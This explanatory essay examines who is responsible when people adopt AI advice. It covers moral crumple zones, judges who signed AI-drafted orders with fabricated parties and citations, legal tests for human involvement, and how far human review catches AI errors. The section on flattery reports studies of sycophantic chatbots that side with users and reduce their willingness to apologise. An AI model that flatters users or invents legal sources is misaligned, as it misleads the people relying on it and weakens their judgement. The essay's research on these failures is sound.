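On one view, anyone who adopts a judgement and signs it is responsible for it, wherever it came from. An engineer who signs off a bridge design can't excuse a fault by saying that a colleague suggested the thinner beams.

The best argument for holding the signer responsible is that other people rely on a signature to know whom to ask about a decision and whom to hold to it. They can't rely on it if the signer may later shift responsibility to somebody else. Signing also gives the signer a reason to check the advice. Habgood-Coote's account of advice supports the same conclusion, since the person who asked remains responsible for deciding.

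There is also nobody else in the conversation to hold responsible. Software can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, and its apologies count for little. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, in which the person apologising has the standing to accept blame and commits to reform. A chatbot can say "I'm sorry", but it is doubtful that it has that standing or can commit to reform.

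Unlike an assistant, a colleague who gives bad advice can lose their reputation, has to explain themselves afterwards and usually advises only a few people. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant about job offers, and its training has made it recommend accepting slightly too often. If this changes two decisions in every hundred, 20,000 people take jobs they would otherwise have refused. Each is responsible for their own decision, but none could have spotted the bias from a single chat. Only the developer, or a researcher comparing many chats, could find it, and only the developer could correct it.

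### The case that people absorb the blame

Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a complicated automated system takes the blame for its failures despite having barely controlled it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one tank, so the operators inferred it from another, wrongly concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, but newspapers mostly reported human error.

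Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, failed to recover from a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

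Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. The argument is about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and it doesn't apply to every accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that news of those accidents came out slowly, after investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

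The idea fits the hiring manager better than it fits Dana. The operators in Elish's cases lacked time, information or authority. Dana has days to think, can look up the rents herself and is free to ignore the assistant. A manager who has one afternoon to approve 300 unexplained rankings is closer to the pilots' position.

In Elish's cases, other people blame the operator. An operator who mistook the software's advice for their own judgement would agree with them. Someone who remembers that a gauge misled them can dispute the blame, but a manager who remembers the software's ranking as their own judgement would see no reason to.

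This need not give everyone who signs without reading the excuse that they had little control, because the developer's responsibility does not have to reduce the signer's. A court may divide damages between two parties, but it makes no sense to say that the manager must know only 60% of the reasons for a rejection. People can share blame and costs, where Elish's argument is strongest, but not answerability, where the argument from signatures is strongest.

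### Two judges and the orders they signed

On 20 July 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that the law doesn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. That summer, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, also withdrew an error-filled decision in a securities case. The Washington Times (2025) reported that staff had used AI but that both judges had signed the final rulings.

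In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Neither account describes source misattribution, because nobody mistook the AI's work for their own. The fault in Wingate's account was that a signed early draft of an order reached the court's public record without the usual review.

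In his letter, Wingate accepts that judges must make sure the cases in their orders are real. He gives the root cause as "a lapse in human oversight", which blames people rather than the software, as Elish would predict. But Wingate had the authority to demand a check and a staff to carry it out, so the case supports the argument from signatures more than Elish's. The clerk and the intern are closer to crumple zones, though even they had more control than the pilots, because they could have done the research without AI.

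In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court cancelled Wingate's later order against the law and gave the case to another judge. Robinson reports that even the corrected version of the first order had cited a case that doesn't exist, which a news site had questioned in July 2025. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), the appeals court wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. The appeals judges thus held the judge responsible for the reasoning even though they allowed that it might have come from an AI.

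The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate. In February, it had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief that she had drafted with AI and not verified, and for not being forthcoming about it (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Liability therefore depended on the person's role as well as the mistake. Whether Wingate is answerable is a separate question. According to the letter, the errors affected the accuracy of certain information and not the core legal reasoning, but the court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents.

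### Flattery, credit and blame

The best evidence that an AI system can change how responsible people feel comes from research on quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people, and found that the models approved of what users had done 49% more often. The models also took the writer's side about half the time when given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

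The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got replies that approved of what they had done, and others got replies that disapproved. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and apologised or admitted fault in 50% of the letters after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

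These experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism making people more contrite. They also didn't test whether people took the AI's verdict for their own. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they valued the verdict because it seemed to come from outside themselves.

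Two other results are relevant to the worry about wording. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made a significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. If Dana's partner complains that she decided alone, and an assistant assures her that she did what was right for her, she may become less willing to apologise even if she knows the assurance came from an AI.

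People also take credit for an AI's work while knowing that it isn't theirs. In two experiments with 126 participants in total, Draxler and colleagues' *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024) found that participants did not feel that AI-generated text was their own, but tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. Having the AI imitate their personal style did not change this effect. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

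That is knowingly taking credit, not a memory error, but it isn't always dishonest. A politician who puts their name on a speech vouches for it, and few listeners assume that the politician wrote every line. If Dana signs the assistant's acceptance email and sends it unchanged, she has still promised to turn up for work. A student essay is different, because the teacher relies on the name to know whose work they are marking.

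People seem to treat credit and blame differently when they judge someone who has used AI. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked 1,802 people in Britain, China, Singapore and the United States to judge someone who had used a language model. Participants generally gave the user more credit for a beneficial result if the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing, but this made no reliable difference to blame for a harmful result, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. People may therefore give credit according to how much the user contributed but blame whoever used the tool. The experiment was about producing text, so the pattern may not hold for someone who follows advice.

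### How the law tests whether a person decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but people can then ask for a human to step in. Applying this rule requires a way to tell whether a human really took part in the decision.

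Article 22 of the GDPR could protect a candidate whom Dana's new employer rejected, but it doesn't protect Dana from her own decision. The employer can't avoid it just by having somebody click "approve", because guidance from EU data protection regulators requires more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In a case the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because SCHUFA would deny having decided anything and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

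The ruling addresses the crumple zone problem by looking beyond the person who formally decided. That person's own account also matters less. A loan officer may sincerely say "I made the decision", but so would an officer who mistook the score's judgement for their own. How closely the bank's decisions followed the scores is better evidence, although the Court didn't specify how strong the reliance has to be.

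The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Organisations can now use fully automated decisions in more situations than before. They must let people contest those decisions and ask for human intervention, so what counts as "meaningful" determines who gets these safeguards.

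Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also puts duties on developers of high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants but not normally a chatbot that discusses a job offer. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to disregard or reverse the output and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This fits Elish's argument, because a developer can't tell the manager to be careful without providing a way to do so.

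Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software. Employers should check which date now applies.

InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, describes guidance from July 2025 that American judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI and should check everything it produces. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the guidance asks court staff to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

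### Why people can't disclose what they don't remember

A rule that requires people to say afterwards which parts of their work came from AI assumes that they know. Zindulka and colleagues' experiment suggests that they often don't after a week, especially when one side had the idea and the other wrote the sentence. Suppose the essays in a university course contain 100 ideas that a chatbot supplied and students put into their own words, and 100 that students had themselves and the chatbot put into words. At the rates in the experiment, honest students would declare 38 of the chatbot's ideas and 36 of their own:

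100 × 0.377 ≈ 38 

100 × (1 − 0.64) = 36

The declarations would leave out 62 of the chatbot's ideas, and almost half of what they did list would be wrong. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose such details from memory and recommends documenting the work from the start.

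A record made at the time would help people who forget that an AI helped them, but not people who are unwilling to say so. Participants in Draxler and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI had written the text and still didn't mention it. So a teacher or employer who wants honest disclosure needs both a record and a reason for people to show it, such as a promise that permitted use won't count against them.

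Even a complete chat log would show that the assistant told Dana "you can always move back", but not whether she had already thought of it on the way home. The record would have to include a note made before the chat to show that.

The record also has to be preserved. Wingate removed the faulty order from public view and replaced it with a corrected one that carried the same date. The appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

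## What a human signature adds as a check

At the company that wants to hire Dana, software ranks the applicants and a manager signs the shortlist. The signature is evidence that the shortlist is sound only if the manager might have refused to sign. People may take it as evidence just because a person has looked at the list.

### How much a signature is worth

An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One manager forms a view of each candidate before seeing the recommendation, and rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones. Another manager has come to judge candidates the way the software does, and rejects only 15% of the wrong recommendations and 0.5% of the right ones.

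| | Right recommendations signed | Wrong recommendations signed | Chance that a signed recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Manager with independent judgement | 882 | 40 | 95.7% |
| Manager who has absorbed the advice | 895.5 | 85 | 91.3% |

For the two managers, the last column comes from dividing the right recommendations they signed by everything they signed:

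882 / (882 + 40) ≈ 95.7%

895.5 / (895.5 + 85) ≈ 91.3%

The first signature therefore adds nearly six percentage points to the software's own 90%, and the second adds little more than one.

How informative a signature is depends on how much more likely the manager is to sign a right recommendation than a wrong one. The independent manager is 2.45 times as likely to sign a right one (98% against 40%), and the other manager only 1.17 times as likely (99.5% against 85%). Frequent refusals alone don't make a signature informative. A manager who rejected a fifth of the recommendations at random would sign 720 right ones and 80 wrong ones, which is still 90% right.

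An employer could easily miss the difference, because the signatures look the same and checking the rejections wouldn't reveal it. The independent manager rejects 78 recommendations, 60 of them wrong, and the other rejects about 20, 15 of them wrong, so about 77% of each manager's rejections are justified. The second manager rejects fewer, but that could also mean that the software made fewer mistakes that month. To tell the two managers apart, somebody has to check the recommendations they approved.

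The mistake grows if a head of department signs as well. The odds that a recommendation is right start at 9 to 1, and someone who takes both signatures for independent opinions will multiply them by 2.45 twice:

9 × 2.45 × 2.45 ≈ 54 to 1, or 98.2%

If both signers have absorbed the software's judgement, the true figure is 92.5% if they miss errors independently and 91.3% if they miss the same ones. The second case seems more likely, since both learned to judge from the same software.

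### Doctors who approve AI drafts

Doctors give similar approval when they send patients a reply that an AI system has drafted. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists to answer messages from invented cancer patients as they normally would. The doctors then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies did not differ detectably in content from the drafts, but they differed clearly from the doctors' own. The drafts contained more explanation and self-care advice, but were less likely to include a recommendation to come in. In 7.1% of their assessments, the doctors thought that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm, and in 0.6% death, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the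 case was.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. Much of the similarity between the drafts and the edited replies has a more innocent explanation, which is that a busy doctor who would have typed two sentences may be glad to keep three paragraphs of sound advice. But that doesn't explain why a doctor who would have told a patient to come in would send a reply without that instruction. The overall similarity suggests that the edited replies lacked such instructions as often as the drafts did. If so, those omissions are better evidence than the similarity itself that the doctors' judgement had changed.

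The doctors also agreed with one another more after editing the drafts. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. As with the two signatures, doctors who start from the same draft will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so the higher agreement might falsely reassure a hospital.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written drafts and planted a serious error in each of four to see how many the doctors would catch. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and five of the 20 doctors noticed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

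At most 35% of the doctors caught any given planted error, which puts them between the two imaginary managers. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message and still left the error in.

Doctors at work are more selective than this suggests. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, several of them from clinics where doctors could use a draft or write their own reply. Staff used 12% of the drafts in one study and about 20% in another. In a third, usage rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but staff sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. In a fourth, doctors kept the pleasantries and substantially changed the rest.

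But doctors may ignore a draft without having found a mistake in it. They may think it too long or too sugary, or find it quicker to type "Yes, keep taking it". These figures show that doctors don't approve everything by reflex, but not how many errors get through in the drafts they use. The systems were mostly GPT-4, and doctors may reject fewer drafts as the drafts improve, which would give them less practice at spotting the bad ones.

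### Absorbed judgement, or just haste?

A manager may sign a wrong recommendation because they have no time to read it, trust the software, don't know enough to evaluate it, or have come to judge candidates by the software's standards. The signature is an equally weak check in each case, but the remedies differ. More time helps a hurried manager but not one who has adopted the software's standards.

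Hiding the recommendation and asking for the manager's own opinion could distinguish the cases. A manager who merely trusts the software could say, "I'd have interviewed her, but the system is usually right." One who has absorbed its judgement would reject the candidate again and give the software's reasons as their own. None of the studies of clinicians here seems to have included this test, so none proves that reviewers had absorbed an AI's judgement. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they had the doctors' own replies for comparison.

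Biro and colleagues planted different kinds of error, which helps a little in explaining why doctors missed them. One was a typo in the name of a medicine, and missing it suggests hasty reading more than a changed judgement. Another was outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, which a doctor could miss by not knowing the current guidance. Any of the explanations could account for missing the child's diabetic emergency. The researchers mention overwork, and suggest that doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine.

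Lack of expertise matters, but it isn't the only factor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
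| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, so misplaced trust explains these errors at least as well as the radiologists mistaking its advice for their own judgement. Correct suggestions may also have improved accuracy, which would explain part of the gap between readings with correct and incorrect suggestions.

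The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than the baseline. It also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, which suggests that the effort of checking is one cause.

Knowing that AI systems make mistakes doesn't seem to be enough protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice to some of the doctors contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those whose ChatGPT gave flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial shows that the advice influenced doctors, but the scores don't show whether they trusted a plausible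 answer or came to see it as their own judgement, because either would have lost them the same points.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a trial with real patients in which researchers found little sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors may have agreed with the chatbot anyway, in which case copying would have left no trace. But they also took histories and examined patients themselves, so they had their own evidence to judge by, unlike a manager who sees only the software's summary of each applicant.

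### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments allow their agencies to use algorithms only if a person oversees each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and related documents from around the world. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions.

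Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do this. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift accountability to the staff who operate them. The second point resembles Elish's argument about moral crumple zones, but Green also objects to how the policies affect the decision to buy the software. An agency that might have rejected an error-prone system can justify buying it by assuming that a caseworker will catch the errors.

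Green proposes instead that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Before anyone relied on the two managers' signatures, someone would have to measure how many wrong recommendations each of them rejects. The legal tests of whether a human really took part in a decision don't require this measurement.

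Green's evidence predates chatbots. The clinics where staff ignored most AI drafts also suggest that people can resist a system when they know the subject and have an easy alternative. Public approval could itself become a formality. But it is hard to argue with the central demand that a policy that depends on people catching errors should come with some evidence that they do.

### Safeguards and what they cost

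Making reviewers write down their reasons is the safeguard with the clearest result. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students draft a data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each student. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing an invented theory. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who simply chose which suggestions to accept took 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who had to justify each choice took 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones.

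If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, as in the example of the managers, an accepted suggestion would be right 91.8% of the time at these rates without the justifications and 95.0% with them. This gain is most of the difference between the two managers. It may be smaller in practice, because half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, and people probably check less carefully when errors are rare. Many of the written reasons were also superficial. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the students made better choices because they reasoned more or because they had to slow down.

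*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that having an AI explain its reasons doesn't by itself reduce overreliance and can even increase it, because explanations make people trust the system more.

Explanations seem to work better when phrased as questions. In an experiment with 210 participants, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* that people recognised logically flawed statements better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it explained the flaw directly. Dana's future employer could have its software display the question, "She has run a volunteer group of 40 people. Does it follow that she has no experience of leadership?"

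*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a similar advantage for hints. In the study, 85 people, mostly students, each used one of four chatbots to help them understand a concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded it at only 1.90 out of 3. On the puzzle, people whose chatbot gave hints did reliably better than those with the standard one. A reviewer who feels sure they understand a recommendation may therefore be mistaken, although approving a shortlist is quite different from learning a concept or solving a puzzle.

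Asking users questions takes time, as do most ways of making a chatbot less convenient. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots designed to be inconvenient. One hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. Another replied only with questions, which raised people's sense of owning the text from 2.00 to 4.25 on a five-point scale and roughly doubled how much of their own writing they could recall.

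But the chatbot that asked questions almost doubled the average time, from 3.15 minutes to about 6.1. All six awkward versions took longer on average than writing without AI, so a company that adopted them could lose all the time it hoped to save. Some participants also got around the obstacles. When a chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded them with strings of repeated letters. A manager who has to justify 300 decisions might well paste the same sentence into each one.

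Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the recommendation. Of Chen and Gero's chatbots, the one that required this increased frustration the least. It also increased people's sense of ownership but did not reliably improve their recall. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recorded a first answer to a puzzle. When it differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people and had no comparison with people who hadn't recorded an answer.

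The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions may matter less for accuracy than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI's help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

The stronger reason for recording a view is that it makes the reviewer's independence measurable. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement with an AI doesn't show whether a person relied on it or had reached the same judgement anyway. If managers record their first answers, an employer can count how often they abandon them for the software's. The drawback is that managers must fully assess every candidate, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

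*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested whether a second opinion helps people who are using an AI model's advice. In three experiments, participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with the model's help. When they always saw a second opinion too, they accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. They took longer, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. A dissenting opinion seems to have made them doubt the AI whether it was right or wrong.

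Letting people ask for a second opinion worked somewhat better. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Records of who contributed what, such as the analysis CoTrace produces, take reviewers little effort if software keeps them. They help people trace an error afterwards, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help a reviewer catch one beforehand.

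The most thorough safeguard is to have a reviewer draw up a separate shortlist without seeing the software's recommendation, and to have someone compare the two. The reviewer then can't mistake the software's judgement for their own. Whoever compares the lists will also know which reasons came from where, which matters because Trouche and colleagues found that people are more critical of arguments they believe are someone else's. The reviewer may still not be independent, however. If they work from the software's summaries of the CVs, they will inherit its misreadings, and if they consult another assistant, they may make similar mistakes.

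Assessing everyone twice would be expensive, so a company might do it only for a sample. At an error rate of 10%, a sample of 50 recommendations would include only about five wrong ones, too few to show much about any particular manager. Planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did, is more efficient. Out of 40 planted errors, the independent manager would catch about 24 and the other about six. The company would have to correct the planted errors before they affected any real applicant. Managers who know about the practice may also read more carefully, which would be a benefit.

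### Where "I think" belongs

Unlike the manager, Dana has nobody to review her decision. An assistant that says "I would take it" might usefully remind her that the view is not yet hers. The manager gains less from this wording, because someone whose job is to check a ranking already knows that the software produced it, and "I think this candidate is weak" doesn't show whether the candidate is weak.

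The results on second opinions give another reason for modest expectations of a human signature. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a person and others that it came from another AI model. The effects were similar in both groups, and depended more on what the opinion said than on its stated source.

Still, small changes in how an AI presents itself can affect how much people rely on it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports that people relied on an AI less in writing tasks when it was framed as having values. This framing takes about as little effort as adding "I think", and both present the AI as having a point of view. But less reliance is an improvement only if people reject more of the bad suggestions than of the good ones.

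| Safeguard | Tested effect | Main cost | Does it reveal whether the reviewer would have disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted, with no loss of sound ones | Time, and a temptation to write empty reasons | Partly |
| Questions instead of answers | Better at spotting flawed logic | Up to twice the time | Partly |
| Second opinion, always shown | Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones rejected | Time and another adviser | No |
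| Own view recorded first | Unclear for catching errors | A full assessment | Yes |
| Record of contributions | Untested for catching errors | Little | No |
| Reviewer who never saw the recommendation | Untested here | A second full assessment | Yes |
| "I think" | Untested for catching errors | Almost nothing, unless it makes the advice more persuasive | No |

Like the record of contributions, "I think" is therefore a label that is easy to add and may help people find the source of a judgement later. It is worth adding if it doesn't make bad advice more convincing, but it can't replace any of the safeguards that require a reviewer to do some of the judging.

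### When it is better to defer

The manager might reply that signing nearly everything is the right policy if the software is the better judge. Some medical evidence supports this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped doctors with diagnosis. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors worked on written cases, and those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model would probably have done better by deferring to it more.

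Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI systems did no better than medical AI alone. It attributes this partly to people's tendency to override algorithms even after being told the algorithms are more accurate, a tendency strongest among highly trained experts.

The figures for the independent manager show how a reviewer can do harm. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, 1,000 recommendations include 10 wrong ones and 990 right ones. The manager rejects six of the wrong ones and about 20 of the right ones. If every rejection reverses the decision and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the company would be better off without the review. The manager prevents as many mistakes as they cause when

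0.60 × error rate = 0.02 × (1 − error rate)

which gives an error rate of about 3.2%. When the software does better than that, even a reviewer with good independent judgement makes the decisions worse on average.

The two kinds of mistake are often not equally bad. Sending home a child with a diabetic emergency is far worse than examining one with a stomach bug. If approving a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the same reviewer is worth having as long as the software errs in more than about one case in 600. A reviewer can also ask for more information instead of reversing the decision, which makes mistaken rejections less harmful.

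It is also easier to argue for deferring to the software when there is a right answer to check against. Goh and colleagues could score a diagnosis, but nobody will find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. For Dana's own decision, the software would need to be more accurate than she is about what she wants from her life, and it isn't clear what would count as a test of that.

Even when managers are right to defer to the software, their signatures are no evidence that its recommendations are correct. A company that wants its managers to defer should stop presenting their signatures as a check. It can still name someone who has to explain decisions and correct mistakes, and it can use the time saved to have people who never saw the ranking assess a sample of the applicants. Without that sample, the company has no way of knowing whether the software's recommendations are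 still better than its managers' own judgement.
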